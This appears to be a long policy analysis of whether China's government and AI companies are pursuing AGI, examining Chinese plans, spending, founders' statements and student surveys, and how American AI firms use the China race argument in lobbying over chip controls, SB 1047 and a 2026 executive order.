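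Some other local programmes look more like ordinary industrial policy under a fashionable name. Inner Mongolia held a competition for *applications* of general AI that drew over 120 companies, and Anhui co-hosted a similar one with more than 300 teams. Anhui also offered subsidies to some of the winners that brought their projects to the province. Chongqing Municipal Government's AI plan to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the national adoption target of 90 percent and adds a local target of a core "intelligent economy" industry worth over 250 billion yuan.

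The goal of China's armed forces is "intelligentized" warfare. The defence publisher Janes reports that the new Five-Year Plan supports this goal by stressing AI, unmanned systems and autonomous systems, which an army can field without AGI.

### Two readings of the same record

In *China's AI Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) sums up the more common reading as "adoption over AGI". Rinehart relies mainly on the April 2025 study session, whose main message was to "maintain an application-oriented approach", and on reports that most delegates to the legislature's 2024 session regarded AGI as a distant goal. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kristy Loke similarly see no sprint to AGI and no attempt to concentrate the country's compute. They think Beijing treats AI rather like electricity, whose value comes from wide use.

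Other writers add a political motive. VandeHei (2026) describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in a form they can "monitor and steer" (*Inside China's mind on AI*). Puel (2026) thinks China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control (*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*). If they are right, a machine far more capable than its operators would be a problem for the Party, because it could be hard to control.

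Rinehart also repeats a question from Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, who asked a panel in 2025 whether even a slim American lead would be "nearly intolerable" to Xi if he believed what American labs were saying about AI. The panel largely left the question unanswered, but one possible answer is that Xi did not believe the labs.

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, thinks China is pursuing wide adoption of AI and AGI together, because each supports the other. In Johnson's account, wide use of AI brings growth and revenue, and strengthens the Party's claim to govern well. Frontier research gives China general models that no foreign government can cut off, and companies then use those models across the economy. The state builds data centers, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba turn the results into products.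 Johnson concludes that AGI is "now written into China's operating system for modernization", with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

The texts do not support Johnson's conclusion that AGI had entered the core of China's industrial strategy. Johnson infers this from a June 2025 instruction in which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". But a general large model is the sort of system that DeepSeek and Alibaba already offer. Johnson makes a similar leap with the AI+ plan, describing its use of agents and foundation models as "applied AGI". By a definition that broad, almost any government with an AI policy is pursuing AGI. The AI+ plan's milestones for 2027 and 2030 are adoption targets.

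Johnson's translations also make Xi sound more urgent. In one, Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Elsewhere Johnson translates the same eight characters as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". The Chinese word 先机 means an early opening, and Johnson added "decisive". The addition makes a goal any industrial planner would have sound much more like the "decisive strategic advantage" of American debates.

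Still, Johnson rightly points out that Xi called for advances in basic theory at the April 2025 session, which the adoption reading tends to leave out. Rinehart's excerpts from the session cover industry, education and international cooperation, but not this call. Johnson reports both the call and Xi's wish to spread AI through industry, and thinks Xi gave them equal weight. Five months after Johnson's article appeared, national planners put 通用人工智能 into the Five-Year Plan, which suggests that Beijing has at least some interest in AGI.

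The planners' language is also more combative than Ding's. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes their promise of "extraordinary measures" in AI, quantum technology and other frontier fields, and Chorzempa quotes their reference to "fierce international competition". Much of this concerns self-reliance in chips and software. China would need both for AGI, but it also needs them for its factories and armed forces, and US restrictions on its supply give it a strong reason to make its own. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, calls the plan a big bet and says that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, so the comparison with electricity may understate how much the leadership expects from it.

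On balance, the adoption reading fits the texts better, though it does not mean that Beijing is content to follow. The government wants to lead in AI, and to do so early. But it has not said in any of these plans that its goal is to reach a particular level of machine intelligence, or that reaching it second would be a disaster.

### Where the state's money goes

A serious attempt to reach AGI first would probably need a very large number of chips in one place, because developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips working closely together. The Chinese state has spent heavily on AI, but mostly on things other than large clusters of chips.

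In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China made the best-known pledge, promising the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. The NDRC and the science and industry ministries sent representatives to the launch, where the bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, described large AI models as "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". ChinaTalk's Believer takes the pledge as proof of commitment. The sum is large, at about $28 billion a year, but the support includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as equity, so companies will have to pay much of it back. It also covers robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis.

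Ge named computing centers in the country's eight data center hubs as a priority, and some of those could train large models. But state banks lend cautiously, and a research project that might take decades or fail is a poor candidate for a loan. Although the pledge is good evidence that the state backs an AI industry, it is weak evidence that the state is backing an attempt to build AGI.

The same is true of the other sums. An earlier state AI "megaproject" divided only about $300 million among dozens of small research projects. The third round of the national chip fund is far bigger, at $47 billion, but the amount doesn't show whether the chips are for AGI, cars or missiles. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, reports that loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025 and that some large banks aimed to increase lending to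 innovative companies by around 30 percent.

If the Chinese government were sprinting toward AGI, the sprint should be easiest to see in how the country builds computing capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes how local governments rushed to build data centers to meet official targets, often without checking whether there was enough power or demand. State bodies and state-owned companies also tended to run their own equipment. China ended up with many small, scattered sites competing for the same scarce AI chips. Planners are responding with a national network that sends work to data centers with spare capacity, and are pushing organizations to move onto large public clouds. This is a sensible way to supply AI to thousands of hospitals and factories, but it helps much less with training one enormous model, because chips in different cities exchange data far more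 slowly than chips in the same building.

One item in the Five-Year Plan, a proposal to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters, does point towards centralisation. If the state paid for several of these and handed them to one or two labs, the case that China is not sprinting towards AGI would be much weaker. For now, the state mostly steers companies through prices. Charles Sun, also writing for DigiChina, mentions a proposed 20 percent advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and power subsidies that have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centers using Chinese chips. Sun finds that the state is not ordering companies to build specific models.

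China may not have enough money even to meet its AI adoption targets. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Singer (2025) expects it to miss them, because venture funding for Chinese AI startups had fallen by nearly half in a year and indebted local governments could not fill the gap. Several Chinese chip and model companies have since raised money on the stock market, so this assessment of funding may be out of date. But Singer's argument also shows how much Beijing's plans depend on investors who judge for themselves what will be profitable.

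### Could Beijing be hiding a programme?

China has run large secret weapons programmes before. Its leaders still celebrate "two bombs, one satellite", the state effort that produced the country's first nuclear weapons and its first satellite. ChinaTalk found in early 2025 that Xi had praised this kind of mobilisation in general terms but had not begun a concentrated push for AGI. Outsiders cannot rule out that such a push exists or has begun since, but they can consider what evidence it would leave.

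A secret cluster of 100,000 advanced chips would take chips from companies that are already short of them, and their engineers would notice. It would use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites could photograph its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Leading researchers would leave their companies or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American atomic bomb project partly because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

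A small programme would be much easier to hide. A few hundred researchers looking for a method that needs less compute might leave little trace, and a state team inside a private company could use clusters that look commercial. The lack of visible signs is therefore fairly strong evidence against a giant state-run training project, but weak evidence against a modest research effort.

Secrecy would also prevent Beijing from using its usual method, which depends on a public announcement. As Singer describes it, the central government announces a priority, local governments and private investors supply much of the effort, many projects fail, and some succeed. The nuclear programme didn't need this method because the state already employed the scientists and owned the factories, but in AI private companies employ much of the talent and own much of the equipment.

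Several founders of Chinese AI companies openly say they want to build AGI. If one of them came close, the government could take control of the work without ever having run a programme of its own. This is a more plausible worry than a hidden laboratory, and it means that even a government that is not racing could start with little warning.

### The change of language in late 2026

Official language about AI changed in the second half of 2026, mostly about its dangers. Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that Xi asked how humans can get along with "thinking machines" in his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17. He also spoke of AI slipping out of human control. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati identified this as Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI, although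 he had raised it in January about future technologies in general.

Arcesati was not sure that Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can mean political control, cybersecurity or freedom from foreign suppliers, depending on the context. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu saw a real change of emphasis. Leaders used to put safety near the end of their speeches, and Lu thought they paid it little attention while Chinese models lagged. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, Beijing also wants foreign customers and governments to trust them.

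In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published an article with a starker warning. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article argued that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Sheehan called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and the article did not argue for slowing down.

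*Qiushi*'s website returned to the subject on November 27 with *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a commentary on global governance. It describes AI as improving quickly and autonomously, with highly uncertain prospects. The commentary calls for red lines that nobody may cross and for AI that always stays under human control. It also criticises countries that put their own security above everyone else's, a familiar Chinese complaint about American policy.

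None of this came with a new emphasis on getting to AGI first. In August, an article in the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) described a shift in global competition from the performance of individual models to whole industrial ecosystems. It still described application as the core of AI+.

The warnings do weaken one argument for the adoption reading, that Beijing does not take very powerful AI seriously. In 2024 Chinese delegates in Switzerland treated runaway AI as "almost theoretical", and two years later the Party's leading journal discussed whether it could end human life. If China's leaders came to believe it could, they might become more cautious, or they might decide that they could not let the United States reach AGI first. The next government work report, due in March 2027, will be an early chance to see whether AGI has moved from the five-year plan into the annual one.

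## What do Chinese AI engineers and founders want to build?

The people who run China's AI companies talk about AGI far more openly than their government does. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave an interview in July 2024 that appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) quotes him as saying "Our destination is AGI" and notes that he used the English acronym, which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, was its only funder at the time, so Liang was not trying to impress outside investors.

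Other founders have said much the same. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, said in a podcast that the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI is, not simply to make money. Its founder, Tang Jie, has spoken of research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world". Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot AI after its mission to reach AGI. ChinaTalk quotes him as calling that mission "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI with the Long March, the Communist army's gruelling retreat of the 1930s.

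These founders may not all mean the same thing by AGI. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* gives a common definition of AGI as AI that reaches the average human level across a wide range of abilities, which is a much lower standard than matching the most competent people. Zhang, Zhipu's CEO, also said his instinct was that the four or five main developers of general models would not be reduced to one, so he does not seem to expect that the first company to reach AGI will put the others out of business.

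Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, is the best-known doubter. He has said that "today's most powerful AI is far from AGI" and that nobody knows how to get there yet. He predicted that AGI was more than ten years away, in 2034 at the earliest, while Elon Musk was predicting 2026. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI is at the other extreme. Fudan University's summary of a dialogue with him includes a forecast that AI able to complete 90 percent of human tasks would appear within two or three years. Lee's company has backed away from building its own foundation models and now promotes AI agents for businesses, which gives him a reason to be optimistic about agents.

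### Talking to investors and customers

The fullest account of Liang's thinking comes from a meeting with investors in May 2026, a record of which leaked in July. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the record was genuine. DeepSeek itself has not officially confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). The company was raising 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), and Liang was putting in 40 percent himself.

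Liang told the investors that a full turn to commercial business was still very far off, whereas founders raising money usually promise profits. He said any discussion of product lines over the previous three years would have been a waste of time. DeepSeek works only on what he calls the main line of AGI, which excludes video generation and 3D modelling, and he described its consumer and business products as by-products. This may have been a sales pitch for a certain kind of investor, but it matches what he said in 2024, and he was risking a lot of his own money on it.

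Liang described AI progress as a staircase. The first step was chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. The next is agents, followed by continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. He expects a model that can do this to develop its own successor, and he expects robots to come last. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he said that the first purpose of each new DeepSeek model is to help the company build the next one faster, which he called "the fastest route to AGI".

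Americans who believe in a decisive strategic advantage also start from the idea that AI will speed up AI research, but Liang did not draw their conclusion. He said that there is "no critical point" on the way to AGI, although progress may become non-linear. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that he did not sound as if he were racing against time, and that the dangers of AGI never came up in almost four hours. It adds, fairly, that a company that is behind has reason to hope the race is far from over.

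Liang also said that DeepSeek would release even its strongest models for anyone to download, because he saw no benefit in keeping them closed, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). If he expected the first AGI to dominate the world, he would be giving that power away. For now, though, DeepSeek gives up little by releasing its models. Liang sets prices so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months, and he argued that outside companies running the same models could not match his costs. Releasing a model that can do AI research on its own would be stronger evidence of his commitment, but the government may not let him. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese lab leaders said they felt no government pressure to close their models, but press reports said Beijing was considering restrictions on exporting the most advanced ones.

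Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went further than Liang in a speech to developers and customers in Hangzhou on September 24, 2025. He said AGI now appeared inevitable and would only be a beginning. He expected AI to first learn from humans, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it became superintelligent. In the full text, which appears in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he clearly means AI beyond human ability, and he predicts "super scientists" and interstellar travel.

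Wu was also selling cloud computing. In the same speech he said that the world might end up with only five or six giant AI clouds, and that Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan in AI infrastructure over three years. Earlier that year he had given a commercial reason for pursuing AGI, saying that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. The investment suggests that Wu expects a huge market for AI, but Alibaba could earn a return on it without superintelligence. He gave no date for either AGI or superintelligence, and he did not present the work as a contest with the United States.

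Chinese investors took longer to believe in AGI. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent venture capitalist, had called believers in AGI "delusional" but said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". In ChinaTalk's staged debate of early 2025, the Skeptic argued that China mainly lacked investors who believed in AGI, and that no major start-up, except possibly DeepSeek, was worth more than $3.3 billion. That argument is weaker now that Zhipu and MiniMax have listed their shares in Hong Kong and DeepSeek has found investors for its 50 billion yuan, even though Liang told them not to expect a quick return.

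### How engineers rate their chances

Engineers were less confident when they spoke to one another. On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted AGI-Next, a technical summit in Beijing. The moderator asked four panellists how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in AI in three to five years. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called it a dangerous question and put the chance at 20 percent, which he thought was "already very optimistic". Both published translations, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, give that figure, but Liu's *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* quotes him as saying "below 20 percent".

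Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, thought the probability was quite high. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist, was also hopeful and pointed out that the internet began in America but WeChat was built in China. Tang Jie gave no number, but warned that success with open-weight models could mislead people, because most of the best American models are closed and the gap "might still be widening".

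The panellists named chips as the main physical obstacle. Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, whereas his own team used most of its compute to serve existing customers. Yao wanted China to master lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, and to build better software for its own processors. Lin also regretted a missed chance in 2021, when Alibaba's chip designers, who needed three years to produce a chip, asked him what AI models would look like by then. He would not commit to an answer, and the models' basic design turned out to be the same.

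Liang gave similar figures four months later, putting DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States with about a twentieth of the compute. He said the problem with Chinese chips was that factories could make too few of them. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) calls compute the one thing holding the top Chinese labs back. But Liang also blamed a shortage of high-quality labelled data, and told investors that half of his core researchers were working on it. He thought more time would help with this shortage more than money or chips would, and expected Chinese labs to handle it fairly well within a year.

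Yao was more worried about culture. Once somebody proves that a method works, he said, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months, but too few will work on a problem that may have no solution. When the moderator asked which company would probably lead the next big change in method, Yao named OpenAI.

This confidence in catching up matters to the question of a race because it makes coming second seem tolerable. Lin said he was content not to be the best in the world as long as his models were useful. But Yao's main comparisons were with electric cars and manufacturing, where the leader's product does not design its own successor, so a car company that is a year behind just sells somewhat worse cars. With self-improving AI, a country that is a year behind could fall much further behind. Yao may be right that this will not happen, but no one can tell that from the history of electric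 cars.

### Does general intelligence need a body?

Developers have improved language models largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more compute. Some of China's most respected scientists doubt that this can lead to AGI. Two of them, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, hold that general intelligence needs "embodiment", a body that acts in the physical world. Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Yao, who teaches at Tsinghua, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

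Zhu argues that a language model learns from descriptions, while an agent that acts can see what its actions cause. He likes to contrast a parrot, which repeats words, with a crow that learns to crack nuts by dropping them in front of cars. The crow has few examples to learn from but works out how the nuts, cars and traffic lights are connected.

People who believe in embodiment have influence, but have never had most of the resources. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues found three main routes to general AI in China: large computational models, brain-inspired AI, and direct links between brains and computers. Large models already received the most money and attention, as they did elsewhere. Some local governments have backed AI that learns from the physical world, and CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes efforts in that city to advance general AI by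 exposing it to real-world problems.

The founders of the large labs mostly disagree with Zhu and Andrew Yao about whether a body or higher intelligence comes first. Liang thinks robots are DeepSeek's likely endpoint, but that AI can become far more intelligent before it has a body. He sees no limit yet to scaling language models, and calls world models, which learn to simulate physical surroundings, irrelevant to the search for higher intelligence. Wu's position is somewhere in between. He said AI must learn directly from raw physical data to surpass humans, and gave the example of a carmaker planning a new car. An AI that reads customer surveys learns only what people have put into words, but one with all the data from the cars might design a better car than any human team could.

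Tang objects to scaling for a different reason. He called it the "dumbest" way to raise the upper limit of intelligence, though he said Zhipu would keep doing it. He wants labs to measure "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of resources. This measure is appealing for a company short of chips, but Tang's point also holds for rich companies if the returns from scaling shrink.

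If Liang is right about the order, the contest to reach AGI will take place mainly in data centers, and the American advantage in chips could decide it. In Zhu and Andrew Yao's view, a country would also need robots, sensors and factories where machines can learn by doing. China has many factories, so its official drive to spread AI through industry might also lead to AGI. This would probably be slower, since a robot watching a ten-hour chemical reaction has to wait ten hours however fast its chips are, unless a simulation can replace the experiment. AI would also gain abilities job by job in thousands of workplaces, so it would be hard to say when anyone first reached AGI.

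The embodiment argument has a weakness as a reason not to worry about a sudden lead. Wu observed that AI had progressed fastest in areas such as mathematics and coding, where people have written down the relevant knowledge. AI research is mostly mathematics and code, so a model without a body might learn to improve itself even if it never learned to nurse a patient.

### From OpenAI to Tencent

Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent is the best-known sign that Chinese and American aims may be converging. *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (Yu, 2026) reports that he joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on agents there. By January 2026 he was Tencent's chief AI scientist. At a company event in Beijing that June, he said his personal goal was to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China. CNBC's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach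 employees* (2026) takes this as a sign that researchers returning from Silicon Valley are bringing its vision with them. Wu Yonghui, for instance, left Google DeepMind in 2025 to lead research at ByteDance.

This is decent evidence of a change at the big internet companies, but not that Chinese labs got the goal of building AGI from their American recruits. Liang, Tang and Yang all stated that goal before Yao arrived at Tencent. Yao's plans for Tencent also sound quite practical. In January he talked about giving its chatbot more context, such as a user's WeChat history, so it could offer better advice about what to eat. In June he said the way forward in China was smaller models that perform basic tasks more consistently.

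### What students think

Famous founders may not be typical of the people who will build AI. Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, in April 2024. Eighty percent expected AI to do more good than harm. Half thought it would one day be more intelligent than humans, and only 17 percent thought it could threaten the human race. Forty-three percent opposed a worldwide six-month pause in developing large AI systems, while 35 percent supported one.

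The survey measured attitudes to risk and had no question about whether China should try to reach AGI first. On the closest question, 61 percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, but someone could hold that view and still want China to win. Corvino and Li also warn that students may have given politically safe answers, since they had to supply their WeChat IDs to be paid and the government officially favours cooperation. The students were not necessarily studying AI, and opinions may have changed a lot since 2024.

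Corvino and Li cite an earlier survey in which the Beijing-based Center for Long-Term AI asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a term covering both AGI and superintelligence. About three quarters thought it was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. That forecast is closer to Robin Li's view than to Kai-Fu Lee's.

### Why the government talks differently

Chan calls it a puzzle that China's national plans hardly mention AGI, even though leading Chinese founders talk about it in public and senior officials meet some of them. Chan doubts that Beijing is hiding its interest in AGI, because a government trying to do that would probably stop the founders from using the term so often.

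Chan offers three explanations. First, people in China are unsure how fast AI will progress and whether today's methods can lead to AGI. Second, Chinese discussions lack the American assumption that the winner takes all, so a country that reaches AGI second can still catch up. Third, policymakers see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. Nobody "won" the internet, he writes, and countries competed to make the best use of it.

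The first two explanations account well for the lack of hurry, but they apply to technologists too, so they do not explain why founders talk about AGI and ministers do not. Robin Li doubts the current methods, and Yao Shunyu and Yang Qiang argued that China could catch up. These views help to explain why even people who want AGI rarely describe it as a prize that only one country can have.

Chan's third explanation does distinguish founders from officials, but it doesn't explain why they see AI so differently. Part of the reason may be that talk of AGI helps founders attract recruits and investors, while a promise of AGI at some unknown date does little to help officials, who have to produce growth and jobs within a few years.

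The two groups have had chances to exchange views. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025 to discuss that year's government work report. ChinaTalk notes that the final report called for "the extensive application of large AI models" and for AI-enabled phones and computers. If Liang argued for a national push towards AGI, he did not get one. In May 2026 he told his investors that DeepSeek had to earn its own money, because "the government won't give me a single cent".

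## What do Western AI companies say about China, and why?

Liang's complaint that the government would not give him "a single cent" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claims a year earlier. In its March 2025 comments to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Both companies wanted something from their listeners, as Liang was raising money from investors and OpenAI was asking the American government for help.

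Most large American AI companies say that the United States must stay ahead of China. They disagree about what that requires, and each tends to recommend something that suits its own business.

| Company | What it says the US should do to stay ahead | Its business interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override state AI laws, allow training on copyrighted work, build more power plants and data centers | Needs data and electricity, and wants fewer rules |
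| Anthropic | Tighten controls on chips | Buys chips and competes with Chinese models |
| Meta | Keep chip controls, avoid delays to model releases, allow distillation | Buys chips and releases some open-weight models |
| Nvidia | Sell chips to China | Sells chips |

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March submission and brought it into every policy proposal, according to Transformer. It wanted Congress to override state AI laws, arguing that these laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also wanted developers to stay free to train on copyrighted work, arguing that Chinese developers would probably use the same material whatever the law. OpenAI (2025) sent a second submission that October, which was partly about electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United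 States had added 51.

China does build power plants faster, although that capacity serves its whole economy and not just AI. The copyright argument is too broad, because it would justify exempting American companies from almost any law that Chinese companies ignore. The 2030 date matches the State Council's 2017 plan, which sets no deadline for AGI. But OpenAI put the date in the same sentence as America's approach to AGI, so a reader could easily conclude that Beijing had set one.

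Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies more heavily on the idea that the race has a finish line. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the RAND think tank. A coalition of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face the coalition's AI-strengthened military. The threat would work only if the coalition's lead were large and lasted long enough.

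Other companies' comments on the Action Plan were milder. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Anthropic on China's efforts to build "powerful dual-use AI systems", which have both civilian and military uses. Google wrote that policy would decide the outcome of a "global AI competition".

Meta published Mark Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026, alongside Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Zuckerberg wants the United States to accelerate its own innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". He thinks even a two-month lead is very valuable, because competitors copy new ideas within months. He therefore supports the existing chip controls and opposes any policy that delays American releases "even by a month". He wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models,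 so that officials can prepare while training continues.

Zuckerberg disagrees with his American competitors about distillation. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for help against companies that copy their models on a large scale. Zuckerberg defends a right to "learn from anything you can observe" and says that America cannot lead in open models without it. Both sides say that their own policy will keep America ahead. Labs with the best closed models have the most to lose from copying, while a company trying to catch up has more to gain.

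Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded Trump to allow sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's restrictions. According to Phenomenal World (2025), he argues that China's dependence on American chips is good for the United States. But Beijing wants to end that dependence anyway, which weakens his argument. If it succeeds, the sales will have given Chinese labs more compute while prolonging their dependence only temporarily.

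Amodei and Huang are partly talking about different contests, Amodei about reaching powerful AI first and Huang about market share. Each has chosen the one that makes his company's preferred policy look patriotic.

### Who spread the race framing

*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how the technology industry used the race framing between 2017 and 2025. It draws on public sources such as ads and testimony to Congress, and connects the framing to the policies that the speakers wanted. Lu described the main findings in *Transformer*.

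At first, companies mostly cited competition with China to resist regulation. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate in 2018, after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win the Chinese government's favour.

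Defence contractors cited the same threat when asking for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, a software company whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

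Under Biden, the most influential promoters of the idea of a race with China worried about AGI and favoured restricting China's access to chips. They included Eric Schmidt and researchers at RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under Trump, a different group of investors and companies gained influence and used the same idea to argue for deregulation and exports. Lu and colleagues describe an argument that worked so well in Washington that people with conflicting aims adopted it, rather than a single industry plot. Samm Sacks, a China scholar at the think tank New America, told Lu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

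This kind of study is better at showing who made an argument and what they asked for than whether the argument changed a decision. Palantir might have won its contracts because the Pentagon liked its software, and a collection of statements about China cannot show how often companies lobbied successfully without mentioning it. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded the RAND and Georgetown researchers. Lu discloses this and includes the funder among those who seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

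### The campaign against SB 1047

Companies used the argument in the 2024 fight over a California bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it that February, and it was the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful AI models before release. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe.

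Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI start-ups, paid for stopsb1047.com, a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the state bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already written an essay opposing AI safety regulation, in which he argued that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance.

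The warning would have been true only if the bill slowed American developers meaningfully without doing the same to Chinese ones. The direct cost of testing was unlikely to do that, since tests cost little compared with $100 million of training and the largest labs had already promised the White House to test their models. Chinese companies also faced government checks before release, and Baidu had waited months for permission to launch its chatbot. But those checks were mostly about political content and did not make companies liable for a catastrophe.

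The warning was more convincing for open-weight models. A developer who publishes a model cannot control how others change it, so fear of lawsuits might have led American companies to stop publishing. Start-ups that build on free models, including many funded by venture capitalists, could then have turned to Chinese ones. This was a real risk to America's position in the diffusion contest, but a much smaller one in any race to AGI, because the leading American labs keep their best models closed.

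The companies that would have had to comply disagreed about the bill, and concern about Chinese competition did not always lead to opposition. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that AI's importance to national security called for federal rules. Anthropic, which worries about China at least as much as OpenAI does, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his own company, xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs signed a public letter asking the governor to approve it.

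The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. The China argument may have helped build opposition, but Newsom's explanation does not show that it persuaded him. Six months later, OpenAI cited SB 1047 in its submission as an example of the state rules from which it said companies needed protection.

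Companies have since put far more money into this kind of politics. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group, ran television and Facebook ads about the race with China. That August, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. It opposes policies that it says would help China achieve "global AI superiority". Meta launched two funds of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which favours stronger AI safeguards.

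### The executive order of May 2026

In 2026 opponents of federal oversight used the China argument to delay an executive order. The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company restricted its release. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The drafters stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licences. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

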